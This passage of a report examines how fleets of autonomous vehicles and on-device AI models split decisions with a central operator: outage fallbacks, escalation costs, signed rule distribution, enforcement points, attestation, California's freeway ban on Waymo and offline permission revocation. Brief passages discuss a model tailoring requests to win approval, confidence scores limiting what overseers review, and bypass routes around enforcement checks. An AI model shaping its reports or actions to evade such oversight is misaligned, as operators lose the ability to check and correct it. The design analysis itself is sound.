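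The risk also grows with the number of vehicles. Other drivers can usually get round one stopped car, but many stopped cars can block the crews and ambulances that need to reach them. Waymo's cars did this during a San Francisco power cut (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Hu writes in *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis* that a hundred stopped robotaxis begin "to resemble an infrastructure problem". A test of one car on a closed track would not reveal this, because stopping may be safe when there is only one car.

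Halted passengers also need help at the same time. If 100 call at once and ten employees spend five minutes on each call, the last callers wait 45 minutes. This may partly explain why one passenger in Wuhan got through in seconds while another, according to a post that Carscoops reproduces, needed 30 minutes. An emergency line is also of little use if it depends on the connection that has failed.

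### Pulling over and carrying on

Zhu told Wang that the cars should ideally have been able to pull over. To do that, a vehicle has to sense its surroundings, plan and steer without help, and find somewhere to stop. If an elevated road has a refuge every 2 km, a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second may have to drive for 200 seconds to reach one. A rule that forbids all driving while out of contact would therefore also forbid pulling over.

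A system can also continue with reduced functions. A robotaxi might finish its current trip and accept no new passengers. The delivery vehicles in the example could keep driving, because they don't need permission to steer or brake, but they would not enter any more pedestrian streets. A vehicle already on one needs a separate rule, since stopping among pedestrians may be worse than driving out slowly.

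During an outage, the vehicles can't get remote help with situations they can't handle themselves. Suppose each needs help once every ten hours. If every vehicle that needed help had to stop and wait for it, about 100 of the 1,000 would be stranded in the first hour. That is much better than 1,000 in the first minute, and it gives staff time to bring the rest in, but a fleet can't run like this indefinitely.

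Continuing as normal suits tasks that rarely need the centre. PlantVillage Nuru is a smartphone tool that helps farmers identify crop diseases from visible symptoms, and it works without internet access. UNDP's *Why the future of AI is also local* (2026) cites it as a case for local AI and reports that 48% of rural people used the internet in 2024, compared with 83% of people in towns and cities. Many of Nuru's users usually have no connection. If the tool needed one to work, it would fail in the fields it was built for, with no gain in safety.

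A vehicle that carries on as normal takes a greater risk, because it may miss a rule change from the centre. Waymo's tighter limits on flood-prone roads could not have protected a car that was out of contact when the company sent them.

| Fallback | What must still work on board | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Brakes | Slow machines away from traffic | Collisions and blocked roads, especially if many stop together |
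| Pull over | Sensing, planning, steering and a map | Road vehicles with somewhere to stop nearby | Driving without contact until a safe place appears |
| Continue with reduced functions | The ability to do the basic task alone | Robotaxis finishing a trip; delivery vehicles that skip restricted actions | More vehicles get stuck as the outage goes on |
| Continue as normal | Everything the task requires | Crop diagnosis and other low-risk tasks | Missing a new rule or warning |

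China has started to write such choices into law. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) describes requirements for when an automated vehicle must begin a "minimum-risk" strategy and how it must carry it out. They are due to take effect on 1 July 2027. According to 凤凰网科技's commentary, the June draft also required a vehicle to control itself sensibly when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. A manufacturer would then have to show what its cars do without remote help, and could not rely on a remote employee to fix the problem.

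## How decisions are divided between device and centre

A fleet operator has to choose which decisions to leave to the model on the device and which to send to a larger model at the centre. Deciding on the device avoids network delay and still works when the connection is lost, but the device can only run a fairly small model.

### How memory limits a model on a device

A language model handles a request in two phases. It reads the prompt, processing many tokens at once, and then writes its answer one token at a time. *RooflineBench* (2026) explains why the second phase is slow on small devices. For every new token, the processor has to fetch all the model's weights from memory, along with stored results from the text so far, but it does only about two arithmetic operations per weight. It therefore spends most of its time waiting for data. Ignoring the stored results, the upper limit is

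tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up about 4 GB, and the processor must read all of it to generate each token, so a device that reads 100 GB a second can generate at most 25 tokens a second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a limit of about 19 tokens a second for a model of this size on a phone that reads 77 GB a second, roughly the memory bandwidth of current flagship phones.

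At 25 tokens a second, a ten-token answer takes 0.4 seconds and 500 tokens of reasoning take 20 seconds. A device running at that speed can therefore pick from a short list of actions fairly quickly, but it often has no time to reason at length before acting. Data centres have faster memory, and they process many users' requests each time they read the model's weights, which lowers the cost per answer. A robot usually has only its own request to process, so it doesn't get this saving.

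Real hardware falls short of the limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each serving one user. An L4, a modest data-centre processor, used about 81% of its memory bandwidth, but the much faster H100 used only 27%. The study attributes the H100's result to the time its host computer took to launch each small computation. On the Orin Nano Super, a small board for robots, the software in *LazyWeights* (2026) used 40% to 64% of the bandwidth. At those rates, the device in the example would generate 10 to 16 tokens a second instead of 25.

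A model that doesn't fit in memory runs far more slowly, because the device has to read part of it from storage for every token. If half of a 4 GB model had to come from storage at 2 GB a second, each token would take more than a second.

Sparse models run faster than dense models of similar size because they use only some of their weights for each token. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026), five models sorted political texts into categories on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. Gemma 4 31B took about 29 minutes to sort a typical set of 500 texts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is almost as large but uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, took 5 minutes. A sparse model still needs enough memory for all its weights, so sparsity helps laptops more than phones.

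### The gap between device models and hosted models

The latest comparison of laptop-sized and hosted models on a single scale is *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (13 April 2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The best model small enough for a laptop, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 42 on the company's Intelligence Index, 15 points below the best hosted models, which scored 57. Gemma 4 31B scored 39, while the previous Gemma had scored 10 a year earlier.

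That gap probably understates the difference for a machine that must act by a deadline. Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 by reasoning at length. With reasoning switched off, it generated a quarter as many tokens and scored 37, 20 points behind. At 4 bits per weight, it could generate at most 7 tokens a second on the device with 100 GB/s of bandwidth, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take over two minutes.

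The small models were also much weaker on facts. On a test of whether models know facts and avoid making up answers, they scored −42 and −45, while two versions of GPT-5 with matching overall scores got −10. Artificial Analysis links this weakness to model size and does not expect extra reasoning to make up for it. A device that needs facts about its surroundings is better off looking them up in a map or manual from the centre than relying on the model's memory.

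Both groups have improved since April. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led a revised version of the index with 53 points, according to Artificial Analysis, but scores from different versions are not comparable. On the company's newer Progress Index, the leader in its *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* scores 306, and Gemma 4 31B, one of the spring's best laptop models, scores 254. The leader in its *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, which covers models closer to phone size, scores 242, so it has nearly caught up with Gemma 4 31B, at least on these tests.

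In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on one top gaming graphics card trailed the best models by 6 to 12 months. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's 2026 data show a shorter lag of four months, but that figure is for the most capable open-weight models of any size, which generally need data-centre hardware too.

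An average score is a poor guide to which decisions a device can take, because local models' accuracy varies so much by task. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), the best single local model correctly answered 88.9% of everyday chat queries but only 64.9% of questions that required reasoning. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) compares models on five kinds of call made by a home-automation agent. A local model, Gemma 4 26B, scored 90.7% overall, slightly above the small hosted model Claude Haiku 4.5 at 89.6%. The local model was better at routing requests but worse at writing code. On its weakest kinds of code, such as code that responds to later events, it scored between 50% and 71%, while both hosted models tested scored 100%. An operator could reasonably run the other four kinds of call locally and send only the code-writing to a hosted model.

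Very small models also make different kinds of mistakes. *Less Is More* (2026) describes using models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters in a mobile game, where they had to return hints in a fixed format. Such a model may cut an answer off midway, translate labels that the software expects in English, or return a correctly formatted answer with the wrong content. On a vehicle, the decision point could reject a malformed request automatically, but a well-formed request to enter the wrong street might pass every format check.

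### Escalation to a larger model

An operator can assign whole categories of task in advance, as in the home-automation example, or use escalation to divide the work case by case. In the simplest form of escalation, the device's model answers every case and gives each answer a confidence score. The device acts on answers that score above a threshold and sends the other cases to a larger model at the centre. If the centre sets the threshold, the threshold is a policy, and raising it moves more decisions to the centre.

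The averages are easy to calculate:

expected cost = local cost + share escalated × remote cost

expected delay = local delay + share escalated × remote delay

The device has to attempt an answer before it can determine whether to escalate the case, so every case uses local computing power and time. An escalated case therefore takes longer than one sent straight to the centre.

The example fleet of 1,000 delivery vehicles attempts 100 restricted actions a second. Before each one, the vehicle's model must judge something from a camera image, such as whether a loading bay is free. We assume that the local model takes 0.4 seconds and costs $0.0001 per case, and that the remote model takes 2 seconds, including the network, and costs $0.002. One case in five is hard. The local model gets 98% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones right, and the remote model gets 99% and 95%. With a well-chosen threshold,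 the vehicles escalate exactly the hard cases to the remote model. The expected delay is 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 seconds, and the expected cost is $0.0001 + 0.2 × $0.002 = $0.0005.

| Arrangement | Average delay | Average cost | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device only | 0.4 s | $0.0001 | 9.6% |
| Centre only | 2.0 s | $0.0020 | 1.8% |
| Escalation of the hard 20% | 0.8 s | $0.0005 | 2.6% |
| Escalation with an overconfident local model | 0.5 s | $0.0002 | 7.9% |
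| Escalation with a dead link | 1.4 s | $0.0001 | 9.6% |

Escalation costs the fleet $180 an hour, compared with $720 for sending everything to the centre, and is almost as accurate. But hard cases take longer than average, at 2.4 seconds each, so a vehicle that has to decide within 2 seconds can't use escalation for them.

### When confidence or the link fails

The scheme depends on the confidence scores being calibrated, which means about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are right. Suppose a software update makes the local model overconfident, so that it escalates only a quarter of the hard cases. The share of wrong answers rises from 2.6% to 7.9%. But the average delay falls to 0.5 seconds and the cost per case to $0.0002, so an operator who monitored only speed and spending would think the update had improved the system.

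An underconfident model wastes time instead, by escalating too many cases. If it escalated 90% of them, the average delay would be 2.2 seconds, longer than sending everything straight to the centre. With these figures, trying the local model first saves time only if the vehicles escalate fewer than 80% of cases.

When the link is down, the vehicles lose help with the cases they handle worst. In the last row of the table, a vehicle waits 5 seconds for a reply and then acts on its own doubtful answer. It is wrong as often as a vehicle with no escalation, and it is slower. If vehicles stopped to wait for help, more and more would be stranded, as in the earlier outage example, but a vehicle can usually skip a loading bay and drive on.

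These problems may well occur together. A storm can make camera images harder to interpret and damage the radio link. Even if the link keeps working, a rise in hard cases from 20% to 60% would triple the load on the centre, from 20 requests a second to 60. Requests would then queue, increasing the remote delay in the formula.

### What researchers have tested

Research on dividing work between devices and the cloud is recent and hard to compare. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (Moghaddam, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, selected from 831 records dating up to March 2026, of systems in which several language-model components cooperate across devices, local servers and the cloud. On devices and local servers, most systems used open models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

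Ten of the studies tried the device first and escalated selectively. Within each study, this beat both purely local and purely cloud baselines. These results support the basic idea, but each team chose its own tasks, hardware, baselines and trigger for escalating. One system predicts how urgent and complex a request is. Another stores earlier answers on a local server and calls the cloud only when a new question is not similar enough to an old one. No team compared its trigger with another team's, so nobody knows which is most reliable. Moghaddam and colleagues also warn that sending a case to the wrong model raises cost and lowers quality.

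Nine studies divided the work by level instead. In one, a chief agent turns a telecoms operator's request into an ordered list of steps, and specialised agents carry out the steps in the parts of the network they manage. This resembles centralised command with decentralised execution, but the evidence for it is weaker. Four of the nine studies used only simulations or datasets, and one had no experiment.

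Privacy is a common reason for keeping work on the device, but only two of the 45 studies measured it directly. One tested software that blurs or redacts data before sharing it, and found near-perfect compliance with its privacy rules. The other removed protected health information on the device before asking a cloud model for advice. Most of the remaining designs that cite privacy assume local data is safe and don't test whether a model's output could reveal it. Escalation weakens that assumption further. If each escalated case in the fleet example included its camera image, 20 images of streets and passers-by would leave the vehicles every second.

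The evidence is thinnest for machines that move. A vehicle that changes networks halfway through a task has to keep its state, meaning what its agent remembers about the task and how other agents can reach it. Only three studies focused on keeping state. One examined the security of the protocols agents use to communicate, another dealt with keeping agents reachable behind firewalls, and the third dealt with managing memory spread over several machines. None tested what happens when a vehicle switches between base stations or its connection keeps dropping, which are the conditions that make the problem important. Moghaddam and colleagues conclude that most designs assume better connectivity than their intended settings have.

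### Dessein's result on delegation

Economists studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. In their version, a branch manager (the agent) knows more about local conditions than the head office (the principal). The office can ask the manager for information and then decide, or it can let the manager decide. If their aims differ, the manager has a reason to slant the information. For example, a manager who wants a larger budget will exaggerate local demand. The office, expecting this, will discount the report and lose some of the accurate information in it.

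*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that the principal does better to delegate as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty about local conditions. For example, suppose the right speed for a street varies with conditions that only the agent can see, and the principal's best guess is typically off by 5 km/h. The agent knows the right speed but always chooses 2 km/h more. If harm grows with the square of the error, it is 25 units when the principal guesses and 4 when the agent decides. If the agent instead chose 6 km/h more, the harm from delegating would be 36, and the principal should keep control. Reports from the agent would reduce the harm under central control, but the more the agent slanted them, the smaller the reduction would be.

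The comparison with devices works best for the information each side has. A vehicle's cameras show whether a child is about to step off the kerb, and the centre can't learn this in time. The centre's resulting uncertainty favours leaving steering and braking to the vehicle. The centre knows more about a road closure across town, so the rule for closures can stay central. Dessein also found that the principal sometimes does best to delegate to an intermediary, a role that a regional depot might play in a fleet.

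The comparison is weaker on motives. The manager slants reports to get a different decision, but a vehicle uploading a camera image normally has no such aim. Bandwidth and delay limit its communication, and a better link eases both constraints. A centre can also retrain its devices' models, whereas a head office can't rewrite its managers' preferences.

A device may have the best view of a loading bay and still interpret it less well than a larger model would. Its operator may also not know how far the device's behaviour departs from what the operator wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers a principal who is uncertain about an agent's values, its knowledge and the range of problems it can act on. Delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment of values, but a capable agent with imperfect values can still be a better choice than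 a perfectly aligned one that can act on fewer problems. A model on a vehicle can have this advantage because it can act in emergencies that the centre can't respond to in time. Delegation looks riskier when 1,000 vehicles run the same model, because a flaw in its values or judgement would affect all of them.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. An agent who expects a veto has reason to propose what the principal will approve. This is not a good argument against blocking a vehicle's forbidden actions, since ordinary software doesn't adjust its requests to get them approved. It might apply to a model trained with rewards for getting its requests approved.

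Escalation can shift authority towards the device. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. The centre may have the formal right to overrule any decision, but if it sees only the cases a device is unsure about, the device's confidence score determines what the centre can review. The centre can recover some control by choosing cases itself. If it reviewed a random 1% of the example vehicles' confident answers, it would check about 3,000 an hour. In the overconfidence example, the error rate among those answers rises from 2% to about 8%, so even an imperfect reviewer would probably notice the increase within an hour.

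## How a central rule reaches a device and is enforced there

When an operator leaves a decision to the device, the centre can still limit that decision with a rule, provided the rule arrives intact and software on the device applies it. For example, the California Legislature's *CA AB1777*, passed in 2024, lets an emergency official send a manufacturer of driverless vehicles an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies an area. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The state's emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

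Suppose a gas leak closes four city blocks, and a fire officer sends such a message to the company that builds and runs the 1,000 delivery vehicles. The ban goes through nine steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The officer's message | A rule with a boundary, a start and an end | The boundary is wrong, or the rule ignores vehicles already inside |
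| Testing | The draft rule and records of past trips | A list of actions the rule would have blocked | The past trips include nothing like today's situation |
| Versioning | The tested rule and the rules already in force | A complete rule set with the next number, say 42 | Two employees each produce a version 42 |
| Signing | The numbered rule set and the centre's private key | The rule set with a signature | Somebody steals the key or signs the wrong file |
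| Distribution | The signed rule set | A copy on every vehicle in contact | Some vehicles are offline, or an old server still sends version 41 |
| Check on arrival | The copy, the centre's public key and the highest version accepted so far | Acceptance or refusal | Somebody has reset the stored version number |
| Local decision | The planned action, the rules and the vehicle's position | Permission or refusal | The position is wrong or the rules are out of date |
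| Enforcement | The decision and the command to the motors | The command, or a safe alternative | A command reaches the motors by another route |
| Logging | The request, the decision and the version number | A record for the centre | The vehicle loses the record before sending it |

### Writing, testing and signing

The rule has to test a vehicle's planned route, because a check of its current position would deny entry only after the vehicle was inside the zone. It also has to treat vehicles already inside differently from those outside, since a plain ban on driving there would strand them beside the gas leak. The rule needs an end time too, which the official sets and can extend, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' explanation of its regulations.

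*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends first running a new rule in flag-only mode, in which the software evaluates the rule and logs the result but blocks nothing. The example fleet takes 100 restricted actions a second, so an hour in this mode would produce 360,000 results to examine. But the ban would have no effect during that hour, and the law allows a delay of only two minutes.

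In an emergency, the company could run the draft rule against yesterday's trips instead, which might show, for example, that the boundary includes a depot's only exit. It could also prepare a template in advance, so that staff only fill in the boundary and the times. Kaptein and colleagues suggest templates so that compliance staff can write rules without programming. For less urgent rules, the company can start with a few vehicles and extend the release in stages.

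The centre numbers the rule set before signing it, so the signature covers the number too. It signs with a secret private key, and each vehicle holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. If anyone moves the boundary by one street after signing, the check fails. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact file, but the file may still contain a bad rule. Requiring two employees to sign with separate keys reduces the risk from stolen keys and careless mistakes.

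### Delivery and the refusal of old versions

A 2-kilobyte rule set arrives quickly even over a low-bandwidth link. Reaching every vehicle is harder, because on the earlier figures about five of the 1,000 are out of contact at any moment. According to the California DMV, the manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet". On that wording, a company could apparently comply by issuing the direction within two minutes, even if a vehicle never received it and drove into the gas leak.

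The centre also needs to know when each vehicle starts using version 42. A vehicle may download the new file but keep applying the old one until it restarts, so it should confirm the update only after the decision point has loaded the new rules.

Version 41 doesn't contain the ban, but it still has a valid signature. An attacker with a saved copy could send it again, and so could an out-of-date server. Each vehicle therefore stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. If the number is kept in ordinary storage, restoring a backup also restores the old number, so designers prefer a hardware counter that can only go up.

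Because of this protection, a centre that wants its old rules back has to reissue them under a new number. If an employee types 4,200 instead of 42, the vehicles will reject version 43, and the centre has to continue from 4,201. Version numbers also don't help against somebody who blocks every new message, because the vehicle can't detect that a newer version exists. An expiry date on the rule set limits how long the vehicle can keep using the old rules.

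### Decision, enforcement and logging

Suppose vehicle 417 plans a route through the closed blocks. Its software has to describe the plan in a form that the decision point can check. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, the proposal for shared company rules mentioned earlier, uses four fields: principal, action, resource and context. Here they would be vehicle 417, "enter", the street, and the time and current delivery. The evaluation then has two outputs:

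Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

In this formula, q is the request, Π is the set of policies, d is the decision, and Γ is a list of obligations, which are actions the system must then take. For the ban, d is a refusal, and Γ might require a new route and a message to the dispatcher. The obligations are more urgent for a vehicle than for office software, because a blocked email just stays unsent, while a vehicle 15 metres from the boundary is still moving and needs somewhere to go.

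The checking software can also fail. Kaptein and colleagues call it a single point of failure, and where regulation requires guarantees, they accept only a fail-closed default, which blocks an action if the software fails or takes too long. This suits the delivery vehicles' restricted actions. But if the vehicles also needed permission to steer and brake, a crash in the checking software would leave them unable to do either.

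Each log entry should include the version of the rules in force. If vehicle 417 enters the zone anyway, its log can help locate the fault. A decision logged under version 41 suggests a problem with delivery. If the decision was logged under version 42, a permission suggests that the zone boundary or the vehicle's position was wrong, and a refusal suggests that enforcement failed. If no decision was logged, the action may never have reached the decision point.

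Such records can contain the data that the rules protect. Kaptein and colleagues therefore suggest storing the decisions separately from the underlying inputs and outputs, and restricting access to those inputs and outputs more tightly. This also saves space. At 200 bytes per decision, a vehicle's 360 decisions an hour take up 72 kilobytes, whereas attaching a 100-kilobyte camera image to each would add 36 megabytes.

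### Why every action has to pass the check

Network engineers faced the same problem two decades ago, when companies wanted one set of access rules for networks full of machines they didn't trust. SANE, a design from 2006, replaced firewalls and access lists with one logically central server. The server decides which machine may reach which service and grants permissions, called capabilities, that the switches enforce. Ethane, from 2007, used a central controller and simple switches. When a switch receives a new stream of traffic, it sends the first packet to the controller, which checks the policy and tells the switch how to handle the rest.

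*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) takes from Ethane the argument that a policy works only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point. If a cable connected two machines directly, their traffic would bypass the switches, and even a perfect set of rules could not control it.

Tran and colleagues apply this to AI agents by running a separate piece of software, a "sidecar", beside each one. Every tool call, message and file access goes through the sidecar, which can allow it, remove sensitive parts, refuse it or ask the user. A control plane that the agents cannot access writes the rules and sends them to the sidecars, but takes no part in individual decisions. A sidecar could therefore keep working during a network partition, unlike an Ethane switch.

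Tran and colleagues argue that an agent can't reliably block its own leaks if an attacker can manipulate it. They are responding to an objection based on the end-to-end argument, a classic principle of network design that is often taken to mean keeping the network simple and leaving the work to the machines at its ends. In their view, the principle favours the ends only for jobs they can do completely.

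Their design, which they offer as a starting point for research, is weaker where it relies on a model's judgement, because such decisions are less predictable than those that follow from a fixed rule. Fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but not from sharing too much information with an approved one. For such cases the sidecar has a second engine that judges context, and the control plane specifies which models that engine may use.

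On a vehicle, the model should be able to reach the motors only through the enforcement point. But there may be other routes, such as a diagnostic port, a forgotten test mode or an older module with its own connection to the brakes. If 1% of the example fleet's restricted actions took such a route, the fleet would take an unchecked action every second. Agents that can write code may create new routes by calling a tool directly or starting a separate process. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat complete interception as an assumption that the system's designers have to make true by limiting or isolating the code an agent can run.

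### Prompts, rule checkers and Simplex

The easiest way to impose the ban is to write it in the model's prompt. This makes a violation less likely, but nothing stops the vehicle if the model misinterprets the instruction or doesn't follow it. If the model follows the instruction 99.9% of the time and one restricted action in 100 concerns a closed zone, the fleet would still violate the ban about every 17 minutes.

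A separate rule checker can block a proposed action regardless of the reasoning behind it. It works best on distinct requests, such as entering a street or opening a lock. Continuous movement is harder to check because a vehicle can reach a state in which every option breaks a rule. For example, if a vehicle needs 10 metres to stop, a checker that refuses entry 5 metres before the boundary acts too late.

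The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, addresses this problem with two controllers. The advanced controller performs well but is too complex to verify. The safety controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine within certain limits. A switching module lets the advanced controller act while the safety controller could still take over successfully, and switches to the safety controller before a successful takeover becomes impossible.

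For the zone ban, the safety controller only has to brake. The AI can keep driving while

distance to boundary > speed × time between checks + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + position error

For a vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second, the limit is 13 metres: 1 metre travelled between checks made every 0.1 seconds, 10 metres to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared, and 2 metres for possible position error. This assumes that the vehicle doesn't speed up between checks. The guarantee holds even if the engineers don't understand the AI, which makes the approach attractive for neural networks.

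But the proof depends on its assumptions about the vehicle and the road. If a wet surface halves the braking force, the vehicle needs 23 metres to stop, and a module still set to 13 will hand over control too late. Stopping must also be safe, which it was not on Wuhan's elevated roads. Simplex suits rules about physical limits, for which engineers can build a simple fallback, but is much less useful for a rule such as "share no more customer data than the task requires".

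### The policy function

Some rules depend on what the device has already done. Reading a customer database may be acceptable, and so may sending an email to an outside address, but doing one after the other could leak data. Kaptein and colleagues write each policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. P is the path, the sequence of steps the agent has completed in this task. s\* is the proposed next action, and Σ is the shared state, a central record of relevant facts about all the agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. It is deterministic, so an auditor who enters the same inputs gets the same number.

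The zone ban is a simple policy function that returns 1 if s\* would take the vehicle into the closed blocks and 0 otherwise. Ordinary access control is similar, since it usually depends only on the agent and the type of action. A rule that a vehicle must complete a brake test before entering a pedestrian street also needs P. A limit of five vehicles in a street at once needs Σ, because no vehicle's own path shows where the others are. A prompt changes which actions the model is likely to propose but doesn't evaluate them, so it isn't a policy function in this scheme.

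The software combines the results of all the policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

It then lets the action pass, pauses it for a correction or a person's approval, or blocks it. When every policy returns 0 or 1, a single violation gives a score of 1. When policies return values in between, several low values can combine into a high score. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a score of 0.40, so a system that blocks at 0.40 would stop the action even though no single policy returned more than 0.05.

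The formula also treats the policies as independent. If a company accidentally enters the same rule twice and each copy returns 0.5, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although the risk hasn't changed. The values may not be real probabilities either. Kaptein and Khan, who are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company whose product uses this approach, acknowledge that the product's scores currently show only how serious a concern is. The paper reports no experiments.

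An offline device still has s\* and its own part of P, but its copy of Σ dates from the last contact. It may also lack steps in P that another machine carried out for it, and its registration may have changed at the centre. If a rule requires approval from a remote person, the device can't add that step to its path, so the rule blocks the action until contact returns.

The formula also assumes that the device has the latest policies, which it may not. Policy changes take effect immediately only for agents in contact with the centre, although Kaptein and colleagues write that they do so across all agents. An offline vehicle that received version 42 enforces the zone ban as well as any other vehicle, but one that missed the update correctly applies version 41 and enters the banned zone.

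### What attestation proves

The centre can check which software a vehicle is running through attestation, which relies on a security chip because tampered software could report a false version number. As the vehicle starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The chip records these hashes in a way that later software can't undo. The centre then sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the recorded hashes, using a key that never leaves the chip. The centre compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. The random number is new each time, so an old response won't work.

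A correct answer is good evidence that the vehicle loaded the approved software. The answer covers version 42 of the rules only if the system also measured the rule file. A vehicle that loads new rules while running has to take a new measurement. An attacker who exploits a flaw after the software has loaded may leave the hashes unchanged.

Attestation also can't show that the approved software works well. The hash of a model's weights identifies the model but doesn't show how it will behave on a wet road at night. Attestation can't show that the cameras are clean or that the vehicle's reported position is correct, either. The vehicle can't answer new challenges during a partition, so the centre's evidence gets older. Anyone who has physical possession of a device for long enough may be able to extract its keys, spoof its sensors or replace the parts that enforce the rules.

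### California's freeway ban on Waymo

In November 2026 a regulator's ban had to reach thousands of vehicles after narrower measures had failed. On 18 May seven Waymo vehicles drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, one of the incidents behind the June recall described earlier. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the vehicles gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo began installing improved software on 16 June and finished on 29 June, about six weeks after the incidents.

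The improved software did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November three vehicles entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

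Waymo also tried a narrower limit. On 6 November it changed its operating rules to reduce its vehicles' exposure to freeway closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three days later, three more vehicles drove into coned-off sections. The new limit may have missed unlisted closures, or it may only have reduced the number of vehicles that came near closures.

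On 11 November the California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. State regulations adopted in April allow the department to limit where a company's vehicles drive, how fast they go and how many there are, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The order covered driverless rides and driverless testing. It became public on 17 November, as Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

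On 19 November Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA over closed freeway lanes. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the entire fleet. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo kept the vehicles off freeways as an interim remedy and was still working on a permanent one.

The DMV's order applied to Waymo as a company. Waymo then had to turn the legal text into limits its vehicles could apply, probably through the same maps and operational controls it had used for the flood rule. The DMV could change the permit, but it depended on Waymo for every later step, from writing the software rule to logging the results.

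A ban on all freeways is much easier to enforce than a ban on closed lanes. Freeways are on the map, so the software can exclude them before a trip begins. A lane closure may be marked only by cones put out that evening. If the vehicle doesn't recognise the closure, the decision point receives a request to drive in an open lane and allows it. The DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

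## Withdrawing permission from a device that is offline

An offline vehicle can miss the withdrawal of a permission just as it can miss a new ban. A city might cancel the fleet's right to use a pedestrian street, or the operator might want to cancel all of a vehicle's permissions because it suspects theft.

A vehicle that works without contact has to carry its permissions on board. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) describes every such credential as a cached copy of a permission that existed at the time of issue. Revocation changes the original at the centre, but the copy on the vehicle, whose signature is still valid, stays the same until a message arrives or the copy expires.

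Parakhin, an engineer at the identity-software company Okta, compares this with a computer processor, in which each core keeps its own copies of data from shared memory. When one core writes a new value, the hardware sends a message marking the other copies as invalid. The message reliably arrives because permanent wiring connects the cores, but a vehicle in a tunnel has no such connection.

### The offline-action limit

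Suppose a vehicle loses contact at noon and the centre withdraws a permission a moment later. No message can reach the vehicle. If its operator lets it work offline for a time L, and it takes v restricted actions a second, then

actions after withdrawal ≤ v × L

If a vehicle in the example fleet is allowed to work offline for an hour and takes one restricted action every 10 seconds, it can take 0.1 × 3,600 = 360 such actions after the centre withdraws its permission. If 100 vehicles lose contact together, they can take 36,000 in total.

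This limit is the worst case. A withdrawal at 12:20 would leave time for only 240 actions, and a vehicle that reconnects early will stop sooner. The operator can lower the limit only by making the vehicle do less offline (reducing v) or by letting it work offline for a shorter time (reducing L). A faster server or stronger encryption changes neither. If the operator sets no value for L, there is no limit on how many actions the vehicle can take offline after permission is withdrawn.

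The formula counts actions, not the harm each one does. Using a loading bay 360 times without permission might get the company fined, while a single entry into a street with a gas leak could kill someone. An operator can therefore set a different L for each kind of action, such as a day for loading bays and ten minutes for pedestrian streets.

### Four ways to withdraw a permission

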